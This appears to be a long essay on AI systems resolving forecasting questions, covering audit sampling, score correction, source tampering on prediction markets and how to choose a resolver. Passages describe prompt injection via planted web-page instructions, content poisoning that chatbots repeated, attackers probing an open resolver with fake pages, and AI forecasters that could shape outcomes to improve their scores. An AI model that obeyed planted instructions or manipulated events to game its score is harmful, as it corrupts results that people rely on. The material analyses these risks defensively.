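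Errors that aren't escalated also affect comparisons between forecasters more than their number suggests. If three different models all misread a question, an AI forecaster is likely to have misread it too. Escalating the questions on which the models disagree removes many of the errors that such a forecaster wouldn't have shared, so the errors that remain are more likely to be ones it shares.

Kota suggests allowing "insufficient evidence" as an answer for each model. The prompts in the experiment required a YES or NO, even when the models detected that something was missing. On the S&P 500 question, the models identified that forecasts couldn't show what the index had actually done, but they all gave the same wrong answer. If even one of them had been able to abstain, the panel could have escalated the question.

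## How much human checking is needed?

People can catch mistakes that a whole panel of AI resolvers shares, but there would be no point in using AI if people had to resolve every question again. Instead, people can check a random subset of the questions, called an audit sample, and use the results to correct the scores for all the questions.

Careful checking is slow. The expert who checked 100 of the FutureSearch questions needed an average of 13 minutes each, even with AI assistance. More than half took less time, but Bosse and colleagues report that the hardest took up to 55 minutes. The audit took about 22 hours. At that rate, resolving all 1,499 questions would have taken about 325 hours, or eight working weeks.

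### Correcting scores with an audit

To correct a forecaster's score, start with the average over all questions, using the AI's recorded answers. Then score the forecaster twice on each audited question, once with the human's answer and once with the AI's. The average difference estimates how far the AI's errors have moved the forecaster's score, so add it to the first average:

corrected score = average score on all questions, using the AI's answers + average of (score on the human's answer − score on the AI's answer) on the audited questions

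In the FutureSearch test, Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134 on the AI's answers, where lower is better. Suppose it had given the wrong answer a probability of 0.9 on one of the two audited questions where the expert reversed the agents' answer, and 0.4 on the other. Using the right answers raises its score from 0.01 to 0.81 on one and lowers it from 0.36 to 0.16 on the other. The other 98 differences are zero. The average difference is (0.80 − 0.20)/100 = 0.006, so the corrected score is 0.140. (This ignores annulments. If the expert annuls a question that the AI answered, the scorer has to correct both the total score and the number of questions before dividing.)

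The corrected score is uncertain because the expert checked only 100 questions, and because the 1,499 are themselves a sample of the questions someone could have asked. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of the differences / 100 + variance of the recorded scores / 1,499)

In this example, the variance of the differences is 0.0068, and the published results imply a variance of about 0.052 for the recorded scores. The margin is therefore 0.020, which puts Gemini's score between 0.120 and 0.160. Without the AI's answers, the expert's 100 answers would give a margin of about 0.045, and it would take about 500 expert answers to reach 0.020.

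*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method for scientists with a few careful measurements and many machine predictions. For averages, it is the same as the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians already used. It requires no assumptions about the AI's errors, so it works even when a forecaster makes the same errors as the resolver. If forecaster A gave 0.9 to a wrong recorded answer and forecaster B gave it 0.1, the audit adds 0.80 to A's score on that question and subtracts 0.80 from B's.

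One audit can serve any number of forecasters, because the true answer to a question doesn't depend on who forecast it, but the scorer must still recalculate the correction for each forecaster. People who test coding agents, by contrast, have to check each agent's work separately. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), reusing an AI judge's error rates on an agent's old version to correct the judge's verdicts on the new one raised the error in comparing the two versions from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

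If the AI is inaccurate, the correction can add more noise than it removes. *PPI++* (2023) therefore takes a weighted average of the corrected score and the score from the human answers alone, with weights chosen to minimize noise. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that when outcomes are binary and samples are large, this average is as precise as any method can be with the same data. It is also more precise than estimating the AI's error rates and correcting for them.

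### How large should the audit be?

The table shows the cost and precision of different audits of the FutureSearch questions, assuming the resolver got 2% of them wrong. The margin of error covers only the uncertainty from not checking every question, and it assumes the differences vary as much as they do in the example.

| Questions audited | Hours of work | Margin of error | Chance of finding no wrong answers |
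|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6.5 | 0.029 | 55% |
| 100 | 22 | 0.016 | 13% |
| 400 | 87 | 0.007 | Below 0.1% |
| 1,499 | 325 | 0 | 0% |

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends at least 30 human answers. That may be enough for a judge that is often wrong, but this resolver got only about 30 of 1,499 answers wrong, so an audit of 30 would more often than not find no errors. The correction would then be zero, with no apparent uncertainty. For such cases, Arawjo suggests adding two made-up items to the audit, with one error in each direction. This keeps the correction at zero but gives it a margin of error.

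Small audits can also give a false sense of precision when errors are common. In Li's simulated audits of AI agents doing web tasks, intervals that should have contained the right value 95% of the time did so 89.8% of the time with 20 audited tasks and 94.1% with 80.

Comparing two forecasters may take fewer audits than measuring either one's score, because an error that affects both scores equally doesn't change the gap between them. Suppose the probabilities that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 gave to the wrong answers typically differed by 0.2, in either direction. The margin of error on the gap would then be about 0.011 after auditing 100 questions and 0.005 after auditing 400. Gemini's lead was 0.015, so 100 audits might just be enough to show that the resolver's errors didn't create it.

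Scores can need correction even when the AI agrees closely with people. Arawjo simulated comparisons in which there was no real difference. A biased AI judge could have a kappa of 0.81 with human raters (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect) and still produce a statistically significant difference about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends stating whether published scores are corrected and by what method, how large the human-checked sample was, and the judge's error rates in that sample.

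### When AI judges save little work

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that the savings are often much smaller than in the FutureSearch example. If a judge is no more accurate than the system it judges, no unbiased correction can cut the number of human answers needed by more than half.

Suppose a model gets 950 out of 1,000 questions right, and a judge makes 50 mistakes in marking its answers. At best, the judge catches all 50 wrong answers. Its 50 mistakes then all fall on correct answers, so it rejects 100 answers, half of them correct. A person would have to check all 100 to find out which half.

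In general, the savings depend on the correlation ρ between the judge's scores and the true scores. With the judge's help, each human answer is worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

human answers without it. Here ρ² is 0.47, so each is worth at most 1.9. Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 when the judge is no more accurate than the model, which makes the limit 2. They also calculated the limit for real models on a general-knowledge test and a chatbot test. It was nearly always below 2, except when leading models judged a much weaker one.

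The proof assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, that the judge is right at least half the time, and that people check a random sample. It also requires the correction to be unbiased whatever mistakes the judge makes. The result matters most when judging a task is about as hard as doing it, but resolving a question is usually much easier than forecasting it, because the resolver can look up what happened.

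According to Dorner and colleagues, if the judge makes only a fraction f as many mistakes as the system it judges, the limit for this kind of correction rises to 2/f. A forecaster who favors the right answer on 80% of questions is wrong ten times as often as a resolver with a 2% error rate, which would raise the limit to 20. If the forecaster favored the right answer on 98% of questions, matching the resolver's accuracy, the limit would be 2. This is only a rough guide, since Brier scores aren't simply right or wrong, but it suggests that AI resolvers save the most human work on questions that are hard to forecast and easy to look up.

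*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's true and false positive rates in the estimate. If earlier audits have measured those rates precisely, this could reduce the number of new human answers needed, but outdated rates would bring back the bias. Li found that an AI judge could save very little human checking when comparing two versions of an agent. With 80 audited coding tasks, the judge narrowed the interval for the difference between the versions by only 5%. Two versions tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the judge has little difference to detect.

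### Why some audits must be random

Random checks can seem wasteful when most errors are on questions where the models disagree. In Kota's experiment, the 626 questions with a split or unconfident panel contained 191 of the 203 errors. Someone who wants to fix as many errors as possible should start with those questions.

But those questions are a poor basis for estimating how often the panel is wrong. Its error rate was 31% on them, compared with 17% on the whole set. A person who audited only those questions would also miss the 12 errors on which the models were unanimous and confident.

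Auditors can combine the two approaches by giving every question a known chance of being checked, with a higher chance for doubtful ones. They then divide each result by that question's chance. For the FutureSearch questions, they could resolve all 131 on which the Gemini agents disagreed and a random 100 of the other 1,368. Each of those 100 would stand for 13.68 questions. If the auditors found 20 errors among the 131 and one among the 100, they would estimate about 34 errors in total, rather than the 20 they would find by checking only the disagreements.

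Targeting can make the estimate more precise if errors are concentrated in the doubtful questions. On Kota's questions, an audit that put 78% of its checks on the 626 doubtful ones would estimate the error rate as precisely as a purely random audit almost 1.5 times as large. But when Li tried something similar with web agents, oversampling the tasks on which the judge gave two agents different verdicts, the intervals were slightly wider on average than when tasks were chosen at random (0.146 compared with 0.138).

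Arawjo also warns against using the same audited items both to adjust a judge and to correct its scores. A developer who rewrites the resolver's prompt to fix the errors from one audit needs a new random sample to measure the resolver's new accuracy. Rerunning the resolver on a fixed set of old questions can show whether it has changed, but Li points out that this test can't detect new errors on new material.

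### Audit by lottery

Forecasters must not know in advance which questions people will check. Take the earlier example of obscure regulatory decisions, where 40% of questions should resolve YES but the AI records YES for only 12%. If a forecaster knew which 100 of the 1,499 questions people would check, it could say 40% on those and 12% on the rest. Its corrected Brier score would be about 0.17, better than the 0.24 it would get for honestly saying 40% on every question. The correction would fail because the forecasts on the checked questions would differ from those on the rest.

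The organizers should therefore draw the audit sample at random after forecasting closes. They should also wait until the AI has recorded its answers, so that nobody can take extra care over the audited questions. If they agree beforehand to use a public source of random numbers, such as a state lottery, others can verify that they didn't pick convenient questions.

This kind of lottery can give forecasters a reason to predict the truth even when people check very few questions. Let A be a forecast's score on the AI's answer, H its score on the human's answer, and c the chance that a person checks the question. An unchecked question scores A, and a checked one scores

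A + (H − A) / c

The expected score is then

(1 − c)A + c[A + (H − A)/c] = H

On average, the forecaster gets the score the human's answer would give, so it does best by predicting what a careful human would find. Averaged over all the questions, this is the same correction as before.

The division by c is essential. If people checked one question in 15 and each checked question scored H, the AI's answer would still determine the score on the other 14. The best forecast in the regulatory example would then be about 14% instead of 40%.

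The drawback is that scores are noisy. A forecaster who gave a probability of 0.9 to a wrong answer scores 0.01 if nobody checks the question and about 12 if somebody does. This noise averages out over thousands of questions, but in a tournament with 50, the prize could depend largely on whose mistakes were randomly selected for checking.

### When the checkers are wrong

An audit corrects scores toward people's answers, which are sometimes wrong. In one dataset that Li used, pairs of experts judged whether AI agents had completed each of 84 web tasks, and they agreed on 89.3% of the tasks. When two experts disagree on a yes-or-no judgment, one of them must be wrong, so their average error rate was at least 5%.

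Checkers with that error rate couldn't measure a resolver that is wrong 2% of the time. If their mistakes were independent of the resolver's, the two would disagree on 6.8% of questions, and most of those disagreements would be the checkers' mistakes.

AI can already be more accurate than human reviewers on some tasks. In *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, Luo and Gao (2026) describe how Meta evaluates AI agents that talk to businesses' customers. They score both AI and human review by subtracting the rate of false alarms from the share of real problems detected, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The AI judge scored higher than the human process on problems caused by information the business hadn't supplied (0.686 to 0.553), but lower on failures of the agent itself (0.550 to 0.611). Neither ranking is certain, because the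 paper reports no margins of error for the differences and experts had to revise some of the reference answers.

The same project shows why audits are worth having. The AI judge had been in use for more than a year, and the usual measures of its parts looked acceptable. But when auditors first measured the whole system on live conversations, its score for detecting the agent's failures was −0.022, no better than chance.

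People who are less accurate than the AI can still be useful for comparing forecasters if they make different mistakes. In the earlier worst case for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, a resolver that was wrong on 2% of questions shifted the gap between the two forecasters by 0.032. If human checkers get 5% wrong, but the average probabilities the two forecasters gave to those wrong answers differ by only 0.1, the shift is 0.010.

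AI assistance can undermine this independence. A checker who reads the AI's answer and argument first may accept a mistake they would have noticed on their own. Luo and Gao have the first reviewer judge each conversation without seeing the AI's verdict. If the reviewer and the AI disagree, a stronger reviewer sees both verdicts and the AI's reasoning, then decides. In judging whether one agent had completed its task, this process was 82.1% accurate, compared with 75.6% for the AI alone and 67.9% for people alone. However, the stronger reviewer never sees a mistake that the AI and the first reviewer both make, so a random sample of the answers they agree on needs another check.

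Luo and Gao also hid test items with known answers in the reviewers' queue. This allows continued measurement of the checkers, provided the known answers are right and independent. Late in the project, the human labels always matched the auditors' reference labels. Luo and Gao take this to mean that they could no longer measure human accuracy, not that it had become perfect. An audit of forecasting questions would also show perfect agreement if the checkers copied the resolver.

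### Checking the evidence instead

People who can't resolve a question better than the AI may still be able to check its evidence. A resolver can save a copy of each page it relies on and quote the sentence that settles the question. A program can confirm that the quotation is on the page, and a person can then judge whether the quotation meets the question's criteria. If this took two minutes per question, as with the records in FABench, checking all 1,499 FutureSearch questions would take about 50 hours of work.

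Saved copies are especially useful when a page changes. Opus 4.5 could check the old version of the road safety awards page only because the Wayback Machine had archived it. Whoever writes a question could schedule a copy of the named source to be saved at the deadline.

Saved evidence is more useful for checking a YES than a NO, because a list of searches that found nothing is weak evidence that an event didn't happen. To support a NO on the question about Venezuela-related sanctions, the resolver would have had to save a complete record of additions to the sanctions list between the two dates. Evidence also can't settle what unclear criteria mean. Both sides in the Iran dispute could read the memorandum, but they still disagreed about what the criteria required.

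Mathematics offers the strongest form of checkable evidence. For example, on 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had produced the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It has 17 million lines, so reading one line per second without a break would take more than six months. But it is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

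The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's statement, and several checking programs accepted it.

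Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to run the checks. All 175,187 modules compiled without errors, and the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. This didn't require trusting Claude, because it only ran programs, and other people could run the same programs and compare the results. Asking Claude whether the proof was right would have been circular.

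The checking programs can have bugs too. Breitner recounts in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people worried an AI might exploit one instead of proving a theorem. Breitner hadn't seen an AI try this without being asked to. Still, Lean's developers encouraged people to write more independent checkers, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in all the others. Breitner also wrote a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof of its correctness, and the community used it on the Riemann proof.

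People still had to check that the theorem was the right one. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains that a computer can check the proof, but not whether the twenty-odd lines stating the results mean what mathematicians intend. Reading twenty lines is a much smaller job than reading 17 million. It resembles checking that a forecasting question's criteria match what people wanted to know.

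Few forecasting questions allow this kind of check, and those that do may allow it for only one answer. A question about whether anyone would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026 can resolve YES based on the Lean proof, but if no proof had appeared, no program could have confirmed that the answer was NO.

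## Can someone tamper with what the resolver reads?

Saved evidence is useful only if it was genuine when the resolver saved it. Someone who wants a particular answer can try to influence the resolver, for example by bribing a voter, or change what it reads, for example by editing a web page.

An AI resolver is harder to corrupt than a human one. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* cites a Wall Street Journal investigation of UMA, whose token holders settle Polymarket's disputes, which found that in more than 300 disputes over the previous year, a voter had an open bet on the market they were judging. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, argues in a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail* that a language model has no such stake and can't take a bribe. Gensyn is developing an AI resolver and a16z invests in crypto companies, so neither publisher is neutral. But if nobody can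 bribe the resolver, the obvious way to influence its decision is to tamper with its sources.

On prediction markets, the motive for tampering is money. Traders bet $54.4 billion on the Polymarket markets that settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026, according to ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026). In a test of AI forecasters, the motive would be a higher rank. If a forecaster gives a probability of 0.95 and someone changes the resolver's answer from NO to YES, the forecaster's Brier score on that question improves from 0.90 to almost 0. In a test with 100 questions, two such changes would improve its average score by 0.018, which is more than Gemini 3 Pro's 0.015 lead over GPT-5 in the FutureSearch test. That test had 1,499 questions, so closing the gap there would take about 25 changes.

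### The war map

By mid-November 2025, Polymarket had nearly 100 markets on the war in Ukraine, with almost $100 million at stake, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian war-tracking project DeepState accuses crypto prediction platform Polymarket* (2025). In one, traders bet on whether Russia would capture the town of Myrnohrad by 15 November. Polymarket settled that market using an online map from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank in Washington.

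The rules of a sister market, Polymarket's *Will Russia capture Myrnohrad by November 21* (2025), called for a YES if any part of just one intersection was red on the map by the deadline, even if Russia later lost control of it.

Shortly before the 15 November market resolved, someone edited the map to show Russia in control of the intersection. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that there was no sign of such an advance. Traders had put $1.3 million into the market, and a few stood to profit by up to 33,000%. Polymarket paid out on YES, and by the next morning the edit had disappeared.

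The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) called the edit "unauthorized and unapproved" and apologized in its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025). The next day the think tank removed a researcher's name from its website, and a source told Responsible Statecraft that the ISW had fired the researcher. None of this proves that whoever made the edit had placed a bet or taken money. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* puts the apparent advance before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, which was early morning in Washington, but the ISW dates the edit to the following night.

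If the market had the same rules as its sister market, the edit arguably made YES the true answer, because those rules were about the color of a map. One could object that the ISW never adopted the edit as its assessment. Either way, an auditor who applied the rules literally would have agreed with the resolver.

### The government web page

A source can also produce a strange result without tampering. That same month, traders bet about $30 million over four days on when the US government shutdown would end. Polymarket's *Will the government shutdown end November 9* (2025) defined the answer as the first day on which the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, announced that the government was not shut down. The source was the agency's status page.

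Donald Trump signed the funding bill on the evening of 12 November. The White House budget director told agencies the same day that the new law ended the shutdown (Vought, 2025, *Reopening Departments and Agencies*). But OPM didn't update its page until the 13th. *End of Gov't Shutdown Brings More Polymarket Drama* (Squiffs and Capozzalo, 2025) reports that the market's probability for 12 November fell from 97% to 72% by 11 p.m. and to 1% after midnight.

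Polymarket had displayed a banner telling traders to read the rules, and the rules made 13 November the correct answer. Still, a forecaster who gave 12 November a 97% chance would have had a Brier score of 0.94 for that date, despite being right about when the shutdown ended.

### The journalist and the weather sensor

In March 2026, bettors pressed Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, to change a story. He had reported that an Iranian missile hit open ground near the city of Beit Shemesh on 10 March. Polymarket had a market on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and intercepted missiles didn't count, so traders who had bet on NO wanted Fabian to write that only debris had fallen.

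In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket*, Fabian (2026) recounts how polite requests for a correction turned into death threats from someone who claimed to have $900,000 at stake. An acquaintance of another journalist offered that journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian to change the story. Someone also circulated a forged email in which Fabian appeared to agree that Israel had intercepted the missile. The Washington Post's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026) confirms the main events, and its reporters reviewed some of the messages. Fabian didn't change the story and went to the police. Polymarket announced it had banned the accounts involved.

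The Post found that about $200,000 was at stake at the end of 10 March and that traders bet another $7 million while UMA's voters debated the outcome. Most of the motive for tampering therefore arose after the event.

The following month, a weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris recorded two odd evening temperature spikes. On 15 April the reading rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. Polymarket used the station's readings to settle bets on the city's daily high, and Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the markets for the two days attracted about $1.4 million. One trader made more than $21,000. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim's *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* reports that the national weather service, Météo-France, filed a formal complaint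 about tampering, which is evidence of serious suspicion but doesn't establish who did what.

### Would an AI resolver make the same mistakes?

An AI resolver that followed the rules would probably have recorded the same answers for the map and the sensor, since the named source supported them. It might notice that a sudden jump in temperature looked wrong, but a prompt that requires a very literal reading, like the one in the FutureSearch test, leaves it little freedom to act on that. For the shutdown question, an AI that relied on news reports instead of the OPM page would have entered 12 November, which was wrong under the rules.

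Threats against family wouldn't work on a language model, but the model would read Fabian's article, so bettors would have the same reason to threaten him. An AI that had no way to ask Fabian about a forged email might also accept it as real.

AI resolvers are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone puts instructions on a web page telling the AI how to answer. This can work because a language model receives both its instructions and the pages it reads as text, and it can mistake one for the other. A person who came across an order to answer YES would ignore it and become suspicious of the page. Developers train models to do the same, but this only makes the attack less likely to work. If a panel of models all read the same page, they could all be fooled.

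A page can also mislead an AI simply by being false. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article falsely claiming that he was a champion hot-dog eater, and AI chatbots repeated the claim. Gizmodo's *You Can Hack ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* found that Google's AI answers and ChatGPT later stopped repeating it. Hardly anyone else had written about hot-dog eating among technology journalists, so there was little to contradict the article. Many obscure forecasting questions get similarly little coverage. Other sources would immediately contradict a false report that the United States had attacked Greenland, but they might not contradict one about a tender for an undersea cable.

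Schneier (2026) discussed Germain's test in a post titled *Poisoning AI Training Data*, but the chatbots probably found the article by searching the web. A reader commented that the delay was about 24 hours, which is far too short to train a new model. Planting content before a model is trained is a different and slower attack. Hall considers it possible but expensive and uncertain, because the attacker must act long before the question comes due.

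An attacker would also struggle to plant a false report of an event that nobody has thought to ask about yet. They might more plausibly try to make a model rely on a certain website or favor one reading of a common phrase. Forecasters trained on the same material could then share the resolver's errors. But when a question names an existing model, an attacker can no longer change that model's training data.

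Some false content affects forecasters more than resolvers. *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (Allyn, 2026) reports that a fake poll caused concern before the 2026 US midterm elections, but that it may not have been an attempt to rig the markets. Such a poll could move a market's price, but it wouldn't change who won the election. It could still affect a resolver that consults prices, as UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot does. Alethea's *How real-money prediction markets on Polymarket and Kalshi* warns that people who run AI content farms can now bet on the outcomes their content influences. The warning is hypothetical, and Alethea sells protection against such campaigns.

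### Forecasters that can act

An AI forecaster that can publish articles or send emails could help bring about the answer it predicted, by making the event happen or by producing the report that the resolver finds.

Proper scoring rules don't prevent tampering, because they reward a forecaster for making the outcome more predictable as well as for reporting honestly. A forecaster who honestly reports a probability p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an event with an even chance. If the forecaster can raise the chance to 90% and then reports 0.9, the expected score improves to 0.09. Lowering the chance to 10% and reporting 0.1 gives the same score.

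*Evidence Markets* (2026) studies a related problem in markets that resolve based on evidence the traders submit. A trader's correct probability depends on what that trader decides to submit, so several different beliefs can be consistent. The paper designs payouts under which each trader's best strategy, to within a small margin, is to forecast honestly and disclose everything. This strategy is strictly the best when something outside the market settles the question. The stricter guarantee would not cover a forecaster who can influence the outside source.

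The known or suspected culprits in the map, missile and sensor cases were people. These cases are evidence that forecasters with a stake will try to change the recorded answer, but not that an AI forecaster has done so. A cautious organizer could keep forecasting agents from publishing or contacting anyone until their questions resolve. That would rule out testing agents whose job includes publishing or contacting people, and it wouldn't restrain the agents' owners.

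### More than one source

The simplest protection is to require several sources. The forum post *Manipulation-Resistant Prediction Market Derivatives with Language Models* shows that if an AI gives n sources equal weight, corrupting one can change its probability by at most 1/n. With five sources, that is 20 percentage points, which is still enough to lower a probability from 0.6 to 0.4 and reverse the answer. Language models don't weigh sources by a fixed formula, so the limit is only a rough guide.

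The sources must also be independent. One of the bettors complained to Fabian that *The Economic Times*, an Indian news site, was already quoting his missile report. A resolver that treated the two articles as separate evidence would have counted his report twice.

Checking a second map might well have exposed the Myrnohrad edit. But in a later market, Polymarket's *Will Russia capture all of Myrnohrad by November 30*, the rules allowed another map only if the ISW's was unavailable, so they wouldn't help if the ISW's map was available but wrong. Requiring two maps to agree would mean annulling more questions, because careful mapmakers often disagree about a front line. After the odd readings in Paris, Polymarket switched to a station at Le Bourget airport, which is still a single source.

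Adding sources can also change what the question is about. Most of the extra sources would have given 12 November as the end of the shutdown, but under the rules, the answer depended on when OPM announced it. The question writer has to decide whether the question is about the event or the official record of it.

### Copies and delays

An archived copy from before a dispute protects against later changes. If Fabian had given in, a copy from 10 March would have preserved the original report. Saving a copy is easy if someone knows in advance which pages to save. But a copy of the ISW's map at the deadline could have preserved the false edit, and relying only on old copies would exclude honest corrections. It is safer to save the page several times, before and after the deadline, and have a person check any change that would reverse the answer. The ISW now marks its map when the day's changes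 are final, which gives resolvers a better version to save.

A challenge period gives people time to notice tampering before the answer becomes final. Polymarket usually allows two hours. A full day might have been enough in Myrnohrad, where the edit was gone by morning, though a rule that ignored later changes could still have led to a YES. Waiting delays payouts and scores, and it helps only if someone is watching for tampering, which may not be true in a research test with thousands of questions.

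Delay can also make tampering more likely. The threats against Fabian and most of the betting came while the missile market was in dispute. Closing the market when the event is over would at least stop new bets from adding to the motive to tamper.

Gensyn proposes a different safeguard, in which people can overturn an AI's answer only by a large majority. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time regardless of what traders do, the best threshold in Gensyn's model is 95% of the vote. An attacker would then need 95% to overturn a correct answer, but only a little over 5% to protect a wrong one. This rule would make source tampering more attractive, because someone who can corrupt the AI's source can make the AI answer wrongly on the question they care about. Gensyn acknowledges that tampered sources are a separate problem and leaves them for later work.

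### Human review when the stakes are high

A platform could have people review every market above a certain amount of money. With a $1 million threshold, they would have reviewed the Myrnohrad market but at most one of the two Paris markets. The missile market would have passed the threshold only after the dispute began, so the platform would have to keep checking the total until payout.

Human review takes a lot of work. ACDC found that political markets made up 4% of Polymarket's markets but 36% of its trading volume. Reviews in the FutureSearch audit took an average of 13 minutes each. At that rate, reviewing all the political markets in ACDC's data would have taken about 3,800 hours. Investigating possible tampering would take longer, because the reviewer might need to call the mapmaker or compare readings from other weather stations. A reviewer who only reads the same page as the AI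 may spot text addressed to the AI but will probably miss a false temperature.

Tests without bets need a different threshold, so organizers could review the questions on which the leading forecasters disagree most, since changing those answers would change the ranking most. They should keep the reviewers' names private, because bettors can threaten a reviewer as easily as a journalist. The rules must also let reviewers annul a question when its source is corrupt. Otherwise, a reviewer who discovers that someone faked the map could still have to enter YES.

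## How should a resolver be chosen, and when?

If the organizer names the resolver when writing the question, forecasters know which AI system will decide the outcome, but that system may be out of date by the deadline. Waiting until the question comes due lets the organizer use a better model. By then, however, the organizer may already know what each candidate model would answer, and would be choosing the answer by choosing the resolver.

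### Locking the resolver in advance

Andrew Hall argued for a locked resolver in *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* (a16z crypto, January 2026). In his proposal, whoever creates a market writes the resolution criteria and specifies the exact model version, the exact prompt and the sources the model may use. They record all of this on a blockchain, where nobody can quietly change it, and traders can inspect it before deciding whether to bet. At the due date, someone runs the model with the recorded prompt, and its answer decides who gets paid.

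Hall works with the crypto investor's research lab and also advises blockchain protocols. The proposal would give blockchains a new use, but the argument for it doesn't depend on that interest.

Hall accepts that models misread articles and make things up, but argues that a judge "doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable." Traders who know that a model reads "permanent" loosely can allow for that in the price, which they can't do when a committee invents its reading after the event.

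This is a good argument for traders, but other people use prices too. Suppose an obscure event has a 70% chance of happening, and everyone knows that the locked model will miss it 60% of the time if it happens and will never record it by mistake. The contract is then worth 0.7 × 0.4, or 28 cents. Traders who pay 28 cents get a fair deal, but a newspaper that reports a 28% chance of the event is badly wrong. Hall complains about the same effect with human resolvers, where prices come to reflect both the event's probability and traders' beliefs about how the mechanism will rule. A predictable judge makes the effect of those beliefs easier to estimate but doesn't remove it from the price.

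Many of the strongest models are hosted, meaning that they run only on their developer's computers. Developers withdraw old models, often within a few years, so a question about respiratory infections in 2040 can't depend on a hosted model. Writing a hosted model's name on a blockchain also doesn't prove which model the company ran. An organizer can avoid both problems with an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and keep. Gensyn proposes committing to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, as well as to the prompt. The organizer could publish a digital fingerprint of the files, and anyone could later confirm that their copy matched it.

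Even if the rules fix the model and prompt, the answer can vary between runs. In the FutureSearch test, two agents with the same model and prompt disagreed on 70 of 1,499 questions, partly because separate searches can turn up different pages. The rules must therefore also specify which run counts. Otherwise the losing side can run the model again and publish the new answer.

Taking the majority of many runs helps when the model gives one answer much more often than the other. If it answers YES on 90% of runs, the majority of 21 runs will practically always be YES. If it answers YES on only 60%, the majority will be YES about 83% of the time, so the payout still depends partly on chance. Saving the pages from one search and giving them to every run would reduce the variation further, but every run would then lack any pages that search missed.

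The hardest objection to locking in a model is that it may have to judge after a much better one exists. The market might have to pay out on the locked model's answer even if everybody agrees it is wrong. Hall would let people decide when to update the standard models and what to do when one gives an obviously wrong answer. But if people can overrule the locked model, traders also have to predict what those people will do. Gensyn limits this problem by requiring a supermajority vote to overturn an answer, but that also makes a wrong answer hard to correct.

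Openness can also help cheats, because a trader with the exact model and prompt can privately test thousands of fake web pages until one produces the desired answer, then publish it. Gensyn points out that language models' errors are rarely spread evenly. A model may favor whichever account sounds more confident, or be less reliable in some languages and subjects, and an attacker can look for markets where those weaknesses matter. Gensyn recommends testing a candidate resolver on real questions that are already settled, and possibly paying people to find its biases.

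Finally, if every market creator chooses a different model and prompt, two contracts on the same event may pay out differently. Hall notes that traders would find such contracts hard to compare and would split their money between them. He suggests trying many combinations on contracts with little at stake, then settling on a few well-tested defaults. This seems sensible, although low-stakes markets are a poor test of how well a resolver resists manipulation when someone could make a million dollars by misleading it.

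### Choosing by a rule at the due date

A selection rule fixes how the resolver will be chosen but leaves the choice itself until later. For example, the rule might be to use whichever model ranks first on a certain test on the due date.

The idea builds on a June 2024 proposal by Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute for using "LLM-based epistemic processes", which combine a language model with the prompts, search tools and other software it needs to research a question. If developers packaged such a process so that others could run an identical copy, it could serve as a standard judge for subjective questions, which people normally leave to expert judges whose quirks are hard to predict.

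Gooen gives the example of a question about whether people will generally consider some project a failure in 2026. Forecasters could instead predict whether a particular process would classify the project as a failure, averaged over 20 runs. They could test the process on invented news from 2026, so its actual answer should rarely surprise them. The same process could also resolve every question on sites like Metaculus a second time. If a human resolver's answers differed from the process's more often than its known error rate could explain, someone would review that resolver's work.

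Forecasters in this example know which process will judge them, so the arrangement is close to a locked resolver. But Gooen also observed that a model's forecasts are likely to get worse as events move further from its training date, and a resolver's judgments could get worse in a similar way. The resolver can look up recent news but may lack the background to interpret it. A selection rule is one way to keep Gooen's standard judge up to date.

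The question writer specifies in advance the test, the exact time to read its ranking, which models are eligible, the prompt, the number of runs, a way to break ties, and a fallback in case the test has disappeared. When the question comes due, the organizer looks up the ranking, runs the top-ranked eligible model and records its answer, with no discretion at any point.

Choosing the resolver when a question comes due is most attractive for questions that take years to resolve. Nobody has to guess in 2026 which model will still be available in 2036, and the resolver improves as AI does. If a model locked in ahead of time would get 5% of 1,000 questions wrong and its successor 1%, using the successor would prevent 40 wrong answers.

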